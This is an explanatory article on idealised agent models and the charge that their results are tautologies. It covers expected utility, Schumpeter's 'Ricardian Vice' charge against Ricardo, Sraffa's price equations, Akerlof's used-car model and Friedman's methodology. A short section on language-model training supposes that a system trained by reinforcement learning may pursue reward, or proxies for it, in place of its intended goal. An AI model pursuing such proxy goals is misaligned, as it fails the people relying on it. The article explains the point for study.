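# Idealised agent models and the tautology problem in economics and AI theory

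## What is an idealised model, and when is its result a tautology?

Economists and AI theorists often reason about agents far simpler than any person or machine. Such an agent has fixed preferences over all outcomes and always picks the option that ranks highest given its beliefs. Economists use it to work out how prices, wages and trade respond to a change, and AI theorists use it to work out how a very capable AI system might behave. Both groups accept that the agent is unrealistic, and the dispute is over how useful the conclusions are. In a book published posthumously in 1954, the economist Joseph Schumpeter complained that David Ricardo had added simplifying assumptions until his results "emerged almost as tautologies". Critics now make the same complaint about economic models of advanced AI and about arguments for how AI agents must behave. Whether the complaint is fair depends on what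 "tautology" means.

### Models, idealisation and isolation

A model is a simplified stand-in for some part of the world, which philosophers call its target system. Examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* include the scale model of a bridge, the billiard-ball model of a gas and the general-equilibrium model of a market. An assumption is anything the modeller takes as given. An idealisation is an assumption that the modeller knows is false of the target but makes to simplify the work. For example, a physicist studying motion on an ice rink may assume there is no friction, although real ice has a little.

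Philosophers distinguish two ways of simplifying. A modeller can leave properties out, as when an astronomer tracks only the positions of the planets, or distort them, as when the astronomer treats each planet as a perfect sphere. Many models do both. The all-knowing, fully rational agent of economics is a large distortion.

Mäki (2020), in *Puzzled by Idealizations and Understanding Their Functions*, calls idealisations "strategic falsehoods". A modeller knows from the start that her idealisation is false, so she doesn't withdraw it when someone points this out, as people do with an error, a lie or a failed hypothesis. Its purpose is usually isolation, which means studying one cause by assuming that the others are absent, constant or without effect. Mäki compares this to the controls in a laboratory experiment. One of his examples from economics is John Stuart Mill, who in 1836 described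 political economy as the study of a being who desires wealth and can judge the means to it. Mill included two motives that oppose this desire, dislike of work and love of present luxury, and assumed that every other human motive was absent.

When an economist makes an idealising assumption, it is often unclear what she is claiming. Suppose she assumes that a country neither exports nor imports. She may mean that the country's trade is too small to matter for her question, or that the model applies only to countries that are nearly closed. She may mean only that the assumption makes the mathematics easier, or that a later version of the model will drop it. Any of these claims could be true even though the assumption is false. Evidence against one may also not count against another. A figure showing that trade makes up half of the economy would refute the claim that trade is too small to matter,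 but not the claim that the assumption makes the mathematics easier.

### Preference, utility and expected utility

In this literature, a preference is a ranking of outcomes. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome so that a more preferred outcome gets a higher number. The numbers need not measure pleasure or anything else going on inside the agent.

When outcomes depend on chance, the sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. An expected utility maximiser picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose that Anna chooses this way, and can have either £40 for certain or a ticket with an even chance of £100 or nothing. If her utility is the amount of money, the ticket has an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50 and the cash has a utility of 40, so she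 takes the ticket. If her utility is the square root of the amount, so that each further pound adds less than the last, the ticket has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 and the cash has a utility of about 6.3, so she takes the cash. With the square root, she values the ticket exactly as much as £25 for certain, since the square root of 25 is 5. Economists call this £25 the ticket's certainty equivalent.

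Why suppose that anybody chooses by such averages? The classical answer is a theorem by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, which Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, presents to mathematicians new to the field. It starts from four conditions on an agent's preferences between gambles:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two gambles.
- Transitivity: the preferences never run in a circle.
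- Continuity: a small change in the probabilities does not abruptly reverse a preference.
- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them as it was.

If all four hold, there is a utility function u such that the agent likes gamble L at least as well as gamble M exactly when Σ L(ω)u(ω) ≥ Σ M(ω)u(ω), where L(ω) and M(ω) are the probabilities that the two gambles give to outcome ω. Only the zero point and unit of u can be chosen freely, as with a temperature scale. Anna behaves as if she were maximising the average of u, weighted by probability, but she need not calculate anything. An agent that did calculate this over every possible future would need unlimited computing power, which Levine calls a serious drawback of the picture.

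Nobody can observe a utility function directly, so economists infer preferences from choices, an approach called revealed preference. *The Empirical Implications of Rank in Bimatrix Games* (2013) says that utilities have no independent empirical meaning, and that the economist has to ask which observable behaviour some set of utilities could account for. Utilities could account for either choice in Anna's one decision, because taking the ticket fits the first utility function and taking the cash fits the second.

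### Three things that "tautology" can mean

Someone who calls a model's result a tautology may mean that it is true given the model's assumptions, that it only restates one of those assumptions, or that it belongs to a theory that no observation could contradict. Only the last two are real complaints.

Every theorem is a conditional truth, in that its result follows if its assumptions hold. For example, nothing Anna does could contradict the statement "If Anna's utility is the square root of her money, and she maximises its expected value, she takes the £40." In classical logic, a conclusion follows from some premises exactly when the sentence "if these premises, then this conclusion" is a tautology (D'Agostino and Floridi, 2008, *The Enduring Scandal of Deduction*). This is as true of geometry as of economics, so it cannot be what is wrong with idealised models. It does no harm either, because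 an economist who applies a theorem to the world also claims that its assumptions are near enough to true of her target, and observation can contradict that claim. If Anna takes the ticket instead, the theorem still holds, but the economist was wrong about her.

Some results only restate an assumption. For example, if we assume that a country has no foreign trade, it follows that a foreign tariff does not affect its output. The inference is valid, but anyone who doubted the conclusion already had the same grounds for doubting the assumption, so the model gives them no new reason to change their mind. The problem is worse when people repeat the conclusion without the assumption. *Chameleons* (Pfleiderer, 2020) uses that name for models in finance and economics that rest on assumptions with a dubious connection to the real world, but whose conclusions people still apply to it with too little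 criticism. Pfleiderer partly blames the idea that one should not judge a model by its assumptions.

A model's result can restate its assumptions to a greater or lesser degree, and few published models do so as plainly as the tariff example. A partial test is to find the assumption without which the result disappears, then ask whether someone who doubts the result would accept that assumption. If she would, the model gives her a reason to accept the result.

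An empty theory is compatible with every possible observation. For example, no behaviour could count against the claim that people always do what they most want, if what they most want is defined as whatever they do. Friedman (1966), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, an essay first published in 1953, argued that such statements can be useful because part of any theory is a language, a set of tautologies that works as a filing system. "Supply" and "demand" are two headings in it. They sort the influences on the price of a consumer good quite cleanly, because buyers and sellers are distinct groups. They work badly for a day's share prices, because a rumour of a higher profits tax could go under either heading. A filing system can be handy or clumsy, but it predicts nothing, so the objection is to presenting one as a prediction. Friedman insisted that economics also needs substantive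 hypotheses that the facts could contradict.

### Empirical content

The empirical content of a theory is the set of possible observations that it rules out. The philosopher Karl Popper made this idea central to his account of science. *The Model Theory of Falsification* (2022) gives an example from physics. A particle on which no force acts moves in a straight line. Any two sightings of it lie on some line, so the first two can never contradict the theory, but every later sighting can. Similarly, Anna's single choice can't contradict expected utility theory. Her behaviour could contradict it only if we observed more choices or made the theory more restrictive.

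Restricting a theory's parameters can greatly increase how much behaviour it rules out. Suppose Anna's utility is her money raised to some power r. If r can be any positive number, the certainty equivalent of her ticket can lie anywhere between £0 and £100, so any figure she names in that range will fit. If r must lie between 0.5 and 1, the certainty equivalent must lie between £25 and £50, and an answer of £70 would refute the theory. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, found this pattern for expected utility and two rival theories, using the lotteries from an earlier experiment. The theories' mathematical forms alone excluded little conceivable behaviour, but adding parameter values that other researchers had already estimated excluded most of the rest. A good fit is therefore weak evidence on its own, since a theory may fit only because it could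 have fitted nearly anything.

How much a model rules out also depends on the setting. *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (Crawford and Tian, 2026) gives an example with two shopping budgets, in which utility maximisation permits about 82 percent of the possible choices when there are two goods and about 95 percent when there are three.

Some parts of a theory don't need empirical content of their own. Utility theory has an axiom called separability, a technical condition on infinite sets of options that any finite record of choices satisfies. *The Model Theory of Falsification* discusses an argument by the decision theorist Itzhak Gilboa that this counts in the axiom's favour. An axiom that no data could refute does not restrict the theory, so a theorist can adopt it for convenience. That defence works for a technical axiom, but it would be odd to use it for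 the theory's main claim.

### How deduction can still inform

If a theorem is only a conditional truth, it is unclear what anyone learns by proving it. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka called this problem the "scandal of deduction". It comes from a standard measure of information, on which a statement contains more information the more possibilities it excludes. The content of a statement P is 1 − Pr(P), where Pr(P) is its probability before any evidence. A tautology has probability 1, so its content is 0. Since every valid inference corresponds to a tautology, by this measure nobody could learn anything from a valid inference, including a mathematical proof.

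The philosopher Carl Hempel replied that a conclusion can be psychologically new because people had not noticed that the premises contained it. D'Agostino and Floridi think this makes the noticing sound too easy. For statements built from simple yes-or-no claims, one can in principle check every combination, but fifty such claims have about a thousand trillion combinations, and most computer scientists suspect that no fast general method exists. For the richer logic of "all" and "some", no mechanical procedure can settle every case. On D'Agostino and Floridi's account, many proofs need temporary suppositions that the premises do not contain. For example, a proof that the price falls might first suppose that a rival firm enters the market, then suppose that it stays out, and show that the price falls in both cases. The more deeply such suppositions are nested, the more a reasoner with limited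 time can learn from the conclusion.

In a story reprinted by Econlib, the economist Paul Samuelson recalls that the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam used to tease him by asking him to name one proposition in the social sciences that was both true and non-trivial. Some thirty years later, Samuelson settled on Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage, which shows that two countries can both gain from trade even when one of them is better at producing everything. Suppose workers in country A need 1 hour to make a loaf and 2 hours to make a shirt, while workers in country B need 6 hours and 3 hours. A is faster at both. If A trades a loaf for one of B's shirts, A gets a shirt for 1 hour of baking instead of 2 hours of sewing, and B gets a loaf for 3 hours of sewing instead of 6 hours of baking.

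The arithmetic is indisputable, and Samuelson's evidence that it is not trivial was that many intelligent people had failed to grasp or believe it. The economist Timothy Taylor has objected that a great many economic ideas would meet this standard. His objection is fair, but the example still shows that people can accept every premise and not see the result. Deduction cannot settle whether two real countries resemble A and B.

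### How a language model is trained

In AI theory the most common idealisation is that "the AI maximises a utility function". That does not describe how the systems now in use were built. A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a vast set of adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, the network receives some text and assigns a probability to each word or word-fragment that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the numbers to raise the probability of the fragment that actually came next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct fragment, which is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. Developers then train the network further to follow instructions and satisfy human preferences. In recent years, as Levine describes, they have also used training to shape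 its character. Another recent stage is reinforcement learning, in which a program gives the network's attempts at tasks such as mathematics and coding problems a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely.

The training procedure pushes a number up, but nobody writes a utility function into the finished system, and the system need not have one. It might pursue reward or something that correlated with reward during training, or it might have a collection of habits that no single ranking of outcomes fits. Levine warns that an agent trained by reinforcement learning often does not adopt the reward as its own utility function, especially when it is used in conditions that differ from training. He would consider a theory that predicts an agent's utility function from its reward an important advance. Observing the system's behaviour does not reveal its goal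 without further assumptions, because the same behaviour fits many combinations of goals and beliefs about the world. For example, a delivery drone might set a pizza down on a motorway because it has the wrong goal or because its map is inaccurate.

"The AI maximises a utility function" is therefore a hypothesis about what training produced. Like the hypothesis about Anna, it rules out very little until someone specifies the kind of utility function.

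## What was the Ricardian Vice, and was Ricardo guilty of it?

David Ricardo (1772–1823) made his money on the London Stock Exchange, then wrote on economics and sat in Parliament. Britain had come out of the Napoleonic Wars with a huge national debt, and its Corn Laws restricted imports of grain. Ricardo wanted to pay off the debt and free the trade in grain. He based this advice on a theory of how a country's output divides between landowners, workers and the owners of capital. Schumpeter thought the theory was so simplified that its conclusions were nearly worthless, and that Ricardo should not have based advice on them.

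### Schumpeter's charge

In *History of Economic Analysis*, Schumpeter wrote that Ricardo tried to solve his problem with a single equation in four variables: net output equals rent plus profits plus wages. One equation cannot determine four quantities, so Ricardo had to treat three of them as constants. Blancas (2012), in *The Ricardian Vice*, quotes Schumpeter's fullest description of the method, in which Ricardo put as much of the economy as he could into "cold storage", then added simplifying assumptions until only one-way relations remained. Schumpeter's example was the claim that profits depend on the price of wheat, which he called "an excellent theory that can never be refuted and lacks nothing save sense". The claim is true but trivial, because profits can depend only on the price of wheat if everything else that could affect them is frozen.

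In this passage Schumpeter complains that Ricardo's results were close to tautologies and that he applied such results to practical problems. Schumpeter called the second habit the Ricardian Vice. An economist who proved only trivial theorems and never gave practical advice would not have the vice. Elsewhere in the book Schumpeter accused Ricardo of "piling a heavy load of practical conclusions upon a tenuous groundwork". Kurz (2016), in *Is there a “Ricardian Vice”?*, illustrates the charge with two of Ricardo's conclusions, that workers would not bear a tax on wages and that a single levy on capital could pay off the national debt.

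### A corn example

Suppose farmers grow corn (in Ricardo's Britain, any kind of grain) using only land and labour, and pay their workers in corn. On the worst land in use, one worker grows 10 units a year. The farmer pays no rent for this land, because more land of the same quality lies idle. The wage is 6 units, so the farmer keeps a profit of 10 − 6 = 4. His only outlay is the wage, so his rate of profit is 4/6, or about 67 percent.

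Now the population grows, and farmers have to cultivate worse land, where a worker grows only 8 units. The wage is still 6, so profit on this land is 2, or 33 percent. Farmers on the better land cannot keep making a profit of 4, because rivals would offer the landlord up to 2 units a year to use it. They now pay a rent of 2 and are also left with a profit of 2. Landlords have gained, profits have fallen and wages have not changed.

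Manufacturers' profits also fall. Suppose a worker makes £10 worth of cloth a year, and corn costs £1 a unit at first. The wage of 6 units then costs the cloth-maker £6, and his profit is £4. Once the worst land yields only 8 units per worker, those 8 units must sell for £10, or farmers would do better to leave the land and make cloth. Corn therefore costs £1.25 a unit, and the same wage costs £7.50. The cloth-maker's profit falls to £2.50, which is 33 percent of his outlay, as in farming. In this sense, profits depend on the price of wheat.

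Finally, if the government taxes wages at 1 unit per worker and workers must still take home 6, employers have to pay 7. On the land that yields 10, profit then falls from 4 to 3, and workers bear none of the tax.

The equation contributes very little to these results. All output goes to somebody, so some version of it holds in any economy under any policy. The absence of rent on the worst land removes one unknown, but requires idle land of the same quality. The figures of 10 and 8 reflect farming methods and how much corn the country has to grow, which determines how bad the worst land in use will be. The figure of 6 is the fixed real wage, measured in goods rather than money. Given these figures and the absence of rent, we can find the profit by subtraction.

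Some of the results are still informative. A person could accept every assumption without noticing that they imply cloth-makers lose when farmers plough poorer fields. The result about the tax is much closer to a restatement, because its main assumption is that nothing reduces what workers take home, and it concludes that a tax on wages doesn't.

Suppose the wage falls from 6 to 5 when farmers move on to the worse land. Profit then falls from 4 to 3, and the rate of profit from 67 to 60 percent. If the wage fell to 4.8, in proportion to output, the rate of profit would not change. So the rate of profit falls even without a fixed wage, as long as the wage falls by a smaller proportion than output does.

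The conclusion about the tax is more fragile. Suppose the number of workers cannot change for some years and all of them need a job. If each worker cost 7, employers would hire fewer people, and those left without work would offer to work for less, until each worker cost 6 again and took home 5. The whole tax would then fall on workers.

| Case | Output per worker | Employer pays | Worker keeps | Profit | Rate of profit |
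|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better land, before any rent | 10 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 67% |
| Worse land, fixed wage | 8 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 33% |
| Worse land, wage falls | 8 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| Tax of 1 on the better land, fixed take-home wage | 10 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 43% |
| Tax of 1 on the better land, fixed number of workers | 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 67% |

One argument for fixing the wage drew on the economist Thomas Robert Malthus, Ricardo's friend and constant opponent, who had argued that populations grow when workers are well off and stop growing when they are not. If a tax cuts the wage to 5, workers raise fewer children, labour eventually becomes scarce, and the wage rises back towards 6. On this account both answers about the tax are correct, one for the years just after it and the other for the next generation. Even then, the profit of 3 needs a further assumption, since a smaller population eats less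 corn and the worst land might go out of use.

### The capital levy

In 1819 Ricardo proposed to pay off the whole national debt within a few years through a single tax on property. He argued that property owners would lose little, because they were already paying taxes to cover the interest. Suppose the debt is £1,000 and the interest rate is 5 percent. Taxpayers then owe £50 a year for ever. Anyone who can invest at 5 percent would need £1,000 today to meet those payments, so paying £1,000 now is no worse than paying £50 every year.

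Kurz (2009), in the encyclopedia entry *Ricardian Vice*, traces this conclusion, like the one about the wage tax, to the fixed wage. If workers cannot bear a tax, property owners must already be paying the full £50. But suppose workers pay £20 of it. Ending the debt then saves property owners only £30 a year, worth £600 today, so a levy of £1,000 leaves them £400 worse off. The levy might still be a good policy, but it would move a burden from workers to owners, whereas Ricardo argued that owners would hardly notice it.

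### Earlier critics, and Keynes

Several economists had made parts of this charge before Schumpeter. Malthus complained in 1820 that Ricardo explained profits by one cause, the declining quality of the last land brought into use. He thought that anyone who estimated profits this way, even over fifty years, would make "the greatest practical errors". Hollander (1995), in *Introduction to Ricardo*, quotes Ricardo's protest that his theory concerned how productive the last land was, whether because of its soil or the skill of its farmers. In the corn example, a better plough that raised output on the poor land from 8 units to 10 would bring profit back to 4. Ricardo also agreed with Malthus that changes in the corn wage affect profits, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that he thought the wage could never change.

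Two founders of modern supply-and-demand theory raised the objection about equations, and *One Theory or Two?* (Kurz and Salvadori, 2002) quotes both. The English economist William Stanley Jevons wrote in 1871 that Ricardo's school had tried "to determine two unknown quantities from one equation". The school set rent aside, so that output equals profit plus wages, and concluded that profits must fall when wages rise. Jevons granted that this follows if output is fixed. He added that the doctrine might be of some use if there were a natural wage, just enough to support a worker, but he doubted that there was one.

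A few years later the French economist Léon Walras objected that the argument was circular. Ricardo's followers held that the price of a product depends on its costs, including profit. But they calculated profit by subtracting wages from the price, so they needed to know each before they could find the other. Schumpeter's complaint about an equation with too many variables is similar to both objections, and Kurz suspects that Schumpeter simply trusted Walras on the point.

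Schumpeter also brought the charge against John Maynard Keynes. In his 1936 review of Keynes's *General Theory*, he complained that on every page "the ghost of that policy looks over the shoulder of the analyst". He did not yet use the phrase "Ricardian Vice", but in *History of Economic Analysis* he called Ricardo and Keynes "brothers in the spirit" because both sought clear-cut results. Yet Keynes had called Ricardo an "abstract and a priori theorist", and he thought economics would have done better to follow Malthus, because Ricardo had failed to see that demand could fall short. Since Schumpeter accused two economists who disagreed so deeply of the same fault, his complaint must have been about how they reasoned, not what they concluded.

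### Ricardo's own defence

Ricardo knew that his examples were artificial. He wrote in his *Principles* that he had picked the figures at random and was "desirous only to elucidate the principle". Other figures would have changed the size of the results but not their direction. When Malthus objected in 1819 that Ricardo's calculations were bound to be wrong, Ricardo did not deny it but answered that he had never meant them for practical use. The following May he told Malthus that he had "imagined strong cases that I might show the operation of those principles". For example, he had supposed that an improvement in farming doubled the harvest at once. He didn't expect this to happen, but was using isolation to see what an improvement would do when "undisturbed by any other operating cause".

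His defence works well for the numbers but less well for the assumptions behind them. If we replace 10, 8 and 6 with other figures, profit still falls when farmers move on to worse land. But if we drop the fixed wage, the tax may fall on somebody else. Ricardo also applied his principles to politics. In an 1815 essay on profits, he wrote that the principles governing rent and profit had convinced him that the law should leave corn imports alone. In the corn example, imports would let the country give up the land that yields 8 units, and profit would rise from 2 to 4.

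### Did Ricardo have too few equations?

The economist Piero Sraffa, who edited Ricardo's collected works, published the best-known answer to Jevons and Walras in *Production of Commodities by Means of Commodities* (1960). He showed that the quantity of each good the economy produces, the methods it uses, and the real wage are enough to determine the rate of profit and all relative prices.

A small example with two industries shows how this works. The corn industry employs 4 workers and uses up 2 units of iron to produce 12 units of corn. The iron industry employs 2 workers and uses up 3 units of iron to produce 6 units of iron. Employers pay each worker 1 unit of corn in advance. Let p be the price of a unit of iron, measured in corn, and let r be the rate of profit, which competition makes equal in the two industries. The value of each industry's output must then equal its outlay plus profit:

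(4 + 2p)(1 + r) = 12

(2 + 3p)(1 + r) = 6p

These are two equations in two unknowns, so we can solve them without knowing how much anyone wants corn or iron. The only solution with a positive price is p = 2 and r = 0.5. Each industry then spends the equivalent of 8 units of corn and sells its output for 12. If the wage rises to 1.35 units of corn, the 4 and the 2 at the start of the equations become 5.4 and 2.7. The price of iron falls to 1.8 and the rate of profit to about 33 percent.

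The solution also removes Walras's circle, since it determines the price and the rate of profit together. Jevons's missing unknown was total output. Kurz and Salvadori point out that Ricardo took output as given when he worked out profits and prices, and studied changes in output separately, in his account of economic growth. Other economists had defended Ricardo's logic well before Schumpeter wrote. The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell called his argument "a model of strictly logical reasoning" in 1893, and the Russian economist Vladimir Dmitriev put it into equations in 1898. Walras also took some things as given, as every such theory does, including people's preferences and the economy's stock of capital goods.

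Schumpeter was therefore wrong that Ricardo's problem had more unknowns than equations. The two-industry example also partly answers the complaint about triviality. It is not obvious from the assumptions that a rise in wages would make iron cheaper. Iron becomes cheaper because wages are half of the corn industry's outlay but only a quarter of the iron industry's, so the rise increases the cost of corn by more. Profit in the corn example was just a subtraction partly because there was only one good.

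But Sraffa's result does not justify the argument about the wage tax. His proof shows what profits and prices will be if the wage is at a certain level, but gives no reason to think the wage will stay at that level when the government taxes it. Sraffa noted that we could instead take the rate of profit as given and work out the wage. If we did that in the corn example, a tax on wages would have to fall on workers, for a reason just as empty as the one that made it fall on profits.

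### Did Schumpeter misread Ricardo?

Kurz argues that Schumpeter judged Ricardo by the standards of a different theory. In the theory of Jevons and Walras, supply and demand determine wages and profits at the same time, so an economist who fixes the wage in advance appears to have made a mistake. Ricardo took the wage as known while he looked for the rate of profit, and examined changes in wages in another part of his theory. In 1914 Schumpeter wrote that only a "loose tie" connected classical economics to the later theory, but he afterwards gave up this view. He also took Ricardo to mean that wages stay fixed at subsistence. Kurz notes in an encyclopedia entry that Ricardo allowed for history and custom in the natural wage, and considered cases in which workers receive part of the surplus.

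Kurz also argues that Schumpeter's own advice was much the same as Ricardo's, and finds it ironic that Schumpeter condemned Ricardo for it. As finance minister of the new Austrian republic for seven months in 1919, Schumpeter proposed to pay off the country's large war debt with a one-time levy on capital, most of it due over three years. He argued that the country had already borne the real cost of the war, so the levy would remove excess money without reducing new investment. His cabinet colleagues rejected the plan.

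Schumpeter's own support for a levy is ironic, but it doesn't clear Ricardo, because Schumpeter objected to Ricardo's reasons for the tax. His own case drew on Austria's inflation and shortage of capital. A better defence of Ricardo is that he too had reasons that did not come from a model that held most things fixed. He asked what would happen if the debt were still there when the next emergency came. He also distrusted the sinking fund, which the government set aside to repay the debt gradually, because he expected ministers to spend it on something else. He told Parliament in 1823 that if he knew he was going to be robbed of his purse, he would spend the contents himself first.

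Hollander's defence of Ricardo is hard to combine with Sraffa's. On his reading, Ricardo did not treat the real wage as given. As land becomes scarce, the wage and the rate of profit fall together, and how they share the loss depends on the supply of labour and of capital. The row of the table in which the wage falls from 6 to 5 shows this pattern, with workers receiving less corn but a larger share of the output, 62.5 percent instead of 60. If Hollander is right, Schumpeter's charge fails at the first step, because Ricardo never held the wage fixed in his main argument.

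The historian of economics Mark Blaug did not accept this. He listed ten claims that he found in Hollander's work, including the claim that Ricardo never thought of wages as constant, and called all ten false. Hollander agreed that many of them were false, especially those containing the word "never", but said they were not his claims. Blaug also argued that no consistent theory could fit everything Ricardo wrote. In some passages real wages fall along with profits, while in others profits depend only on the cost of producing the goods that workers buy. Hollander has the stronger case on this narrower point. If a worker grows 10 units a year and the wage is 6, producing that wage takes 0.6 of a year's labour. If the worker grows 8 and the wage is 5, it takes 0.625. Real wages have fallen but take more labour to produce, so both kinds of passage can be true. This shows that Hollander's reading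 is consistent, but not that Ricardo held it throughout.

### How much of the charge survives

Schumpeter's remark that the theory "can never be refuted" is true only of Ricardo's theorems. Ricardo also made a claim about Britain, and a lasting fall in real wages after a tax would have counted against it. Malthus did not treat Ricardo's theory of profits as a tautology, since he wrote that the facts were "diametrically opposed" to it.

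The complaint about policy also fails in at least one important case. Ricardo opposed the Corn Laws, but in October 1819, during a depression, he wrote in a letter that removing all restrictions at once would ruin most farmers and many manufacturers. Hollander reports that Ricardo waited until 1821, when manufacturing had recovered, to call for legislation, and that he then wanted gradual change, with due warning and possibly compensation for those who lost by it, except landlords. The historian Terence Hutchison read the 1819 letter as a wise exception to Ricardo's usual style. Hollander replies that Ricardo was just as careful about poor-law reform and the return to the gold standard, and these further cases make it hard to say that he was habitually careless about policy.

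Schumpeter comes closest to being right about the wage tax. Ricardo's conclusion that the tax would not hurt workers does little more than repeat his assumption of a fixed wage. If that assumption is justified by population adjusting, it may take a generation to come true, and a minister who relied on it would be telling workers that the tax would not hurt them when it might well do so for twenty years. Ricardo could have accepted this point without giving up his theory. The economist Jacob Viner observed that he tended to leave out "explicit mention of qualifications whose validity he was prepared to acknowledge". That is a smaller fault than the one Schumpeter described, but it matters a great deal to anyone who acts on the advice. Ricardo's argument about the capital levy has the same weakness so far as it relies on owners already paying all the tax, although his worries about the next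 emergency do not depend on who pays.

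## How can a model with false assumptions teach us about the world?

Ricardo defended his unlikely examples as a way of seeing what one cause does when nothing else interferes. Economists and philosophers have since given several other accounts of what a model with false assumptions can teach. George Akerlof's 1970 model of the market for used cars is a good test case for these accounts, because almost all economists think it taught them something important, though nobody thinks its assumptions are true.

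### The market for used cars

In a simple version of the model, the quality of cars, q, is spread evenly between 0 and 1. A car is worth q to its owner and k times q to a buyer. Owners know the quality of their own cars, but buyers know only the average quality of the cars on offer. Akerlof set k at 1.5, so every car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner.

At a price p between 0 and 1, only the owners of cars with a quality below p offer them for sale. The average quality on offer is then p/2, so a buyer expects a car worth k × p/2 to her. She will pay p only if k × p/2 is at least p, which requires k to be at least 2. If k is 1.5, nobody buys a car at any price above zero.

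For example, suppose the best car is worth £10,000 to its owner and the price starts at £6,000. The cars on offer are worth an average of £3,000 to their owners, and so £4,500 to buyers. Buyers refuse to pay £6,000, and the price drops to £4,500. The owners of cars worth more than £4,500 then withdraw them, which lowers their average value to owners to £2,250, and buyers will pay only £3,375. The price falls by a quarter each round, approaching zero.

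The result is hard to guess from the assumptions. Every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner, so one would expect plenty of sales. Akerlof also worked out what happens if owners know as little about their cars as buyers do. An owner then values her car at the average, £5,000, and a buyer values it at £7,500, so every car can sell at a price in between. Owners as a group would therefore do better if none of them knew the quality of their cars.

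But the collapse depends on k. If k is 2.2, a car picked at random is worth £11,000 to a buyer, which is enough to bring even the best car onto the market, so every car sells. The collapse also depends on the worst car being worthless. Suppose k is 1.5 and the worst car is worth £2,000 to its owner. At a price of £6,000, the cars on offer are worth £4,000 on average to their owners and £6,000 to buyers, so only the worse half of the cars sell. In general, if the lowest quality is a and k is below 2, the price settles at ka/(2 − k). If that figure is 1 or more, all the cars sell.

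The table assumes that buyers compete until the price equals what the cars on offer are worth to them on average. The best car is always worth £10,000 to its owner.

| Who knows the quality | Worst car's value to its owner | k | Price | Cars sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners only | £0 | 1.5 | None | None |
| Nobody | £0 | 1.5 | £7,500 | All |
| Owners only | £0 | 2.2 | £11,000 | All |
| Owners only | £2,000 | 1.5 | £6,000 | The worse half |
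| Owners only | £4,000 | 1.5 | £10,500 | All |

Real used cars do sell, so the collapse in Akerlof's model cannot be literally true of them. Akerlof began with a smaller puzzle, the large price gap between new cars and cars that have just left the showroom. Sugden (2000) points out in *Credible Worlds* that Akerlof gave no evidence about the size of this gap or about how much more owners know than buyers. Yet Akerlof used the model to comment on insurance, the employment of minorities and credit in poor countries, so he evidently thought it revealed something about them.

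### Tendencies

On a view that goes back to Mill, the model shows a tendency, which is what a cause contributes to the outcome whether or not other causes counteract it. Gravity pulls a book downwards even while a table holds it up. Similarly, owners' extra knowledge about their cars might tend to drive good cars off the market even where guarantees keep them there.

In *The vanity of rigour in economics* (2007), the philosopher Nancy Cartwright discusses a model of unemployment by the economist Christopher Pissarides. Workers in the model lose skills while they are out of work. This makes the people available for hire less productive, so firms create fewer jobs. Unemployment in one period then depends on unemployment in the period before, but only if the unemployed lose skills. The claim is that the loss of skills pushes towards persistent unemployment. Unemployment might still fall where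 workers lose skills, for example if an export boom creates plenty of jobs.

Mill took the idea from mechanics. When two forces act on a body, each contributes what it would contribute alone, and the result is their sum. If social causes also add up, then what a model shows about one cause acting alone still holds when other causes are also at work. Mill thought social causes always combine like this, because people in society have no properties except those that come from the nature of individuals.

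Sugden objects that this does not follow. Even if a society is nothing more than its members, the effect of one cause on them may depend on which other causes are present. Suppose a tax alone would cut a shop's cigarette sales by 100 packets a week, and an advertising campaign alone would raise them by 60. If the causes add up, the two together cut sales by 40. But the campaign might make smokers so attached to their brand that they ignore the tax, and then sales rise by 60. To defend the assumption that causes add up, the philosopher Daniel Hausman points to the success of economic models that rely on it. Sugden replies that these models may have succeeded because economists used them only where they had other reasons to trust them.

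A claim about a tendency can also become empty. If good cars sell freely in some town, a defender of the used-car model can always say that something interfered. Cartwright accepts that causes can interfere with each other, but insists that anyone who appeals to interference must say what interfered, in a way others can check. For example, the defender might say that dealers in the town offer guarantees. We could then look for a town without guarantees and see whether good cars stay off the market there.

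### Prediction

In his 1953 essay, Friedman argued that the test of a theory is whether its predictions are accurate enough for the purpose at hand, so false assumptions do not need this kind of defence. He even claimed that important hypotheses have "wildly inaccurate" assumptions, because a hypothesis is important if it explains a lot by a little, which means ignoring most of the circumstances surrounding what it explains.

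One of Friedman's examples is the hypothesis that each leaf on a tree positions itself to get as much sunlight as it can, as if it knew the laws of optics. Leaves don't know these laws, but the hypothesis correctly predicts that they will grow more densely on the sunny side. Another example is the formula for how far a body falls in a vacuum, which works well for a heavy ball dropped from a roof and badly for a feather. The assumption of a vacuum is equally false in both cases, since the air is the same, so we can't tell where the formula works just from how false the assumption is.

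Samuelson replied in 1963 and called Friedman's position the "F-Twist". He argued that a theory's assumptions are among its consequences, since every statement implies itself. If all the consequences of a theory are true, its assumptions are true too. If only some are true, we should keep those and count the false ones against the theory. The hypothesis about the leaves implies that a leaf will move away within moments if we shade it. This is false, so a botanist would do better to keep the prediction about where leaves are thickest and drop the claim that leaves choose their positions.

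Friedman could answer that a botanist who only wants to know where leaves are thickest loses nothing by keeping the story. That is reasonable as long as conditions stay much as they were when somebody tested the prediction. The story is less help to a gardener who wants to know what will happen this week if she puts a large mirror on the shady side of the tree. It implies that the leaves will move at once, but leaves only grow, so the effect will take much longer. Economists often face the gardener's problem, because governments ask them about untried policies.

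Friedman's defence also fits some models better than others. It suits the standard theory of prices, which economists use to predict how a tax will change the total quantity sold. Sugden points out that Akerlof offered no definite prediction, so a defender who cares only about predictions has nothing to test. Friedman may not have held the extreme view that readers usually take from his essay. Mäki argues in *Rereading and rewriting F53 as a realist statement* that the essay mixes ambiguous and inconsistent ideas, and that readers have built several different positions from them. He thinks it can even be rewritten as a defence of the view that theories should describe real causes.

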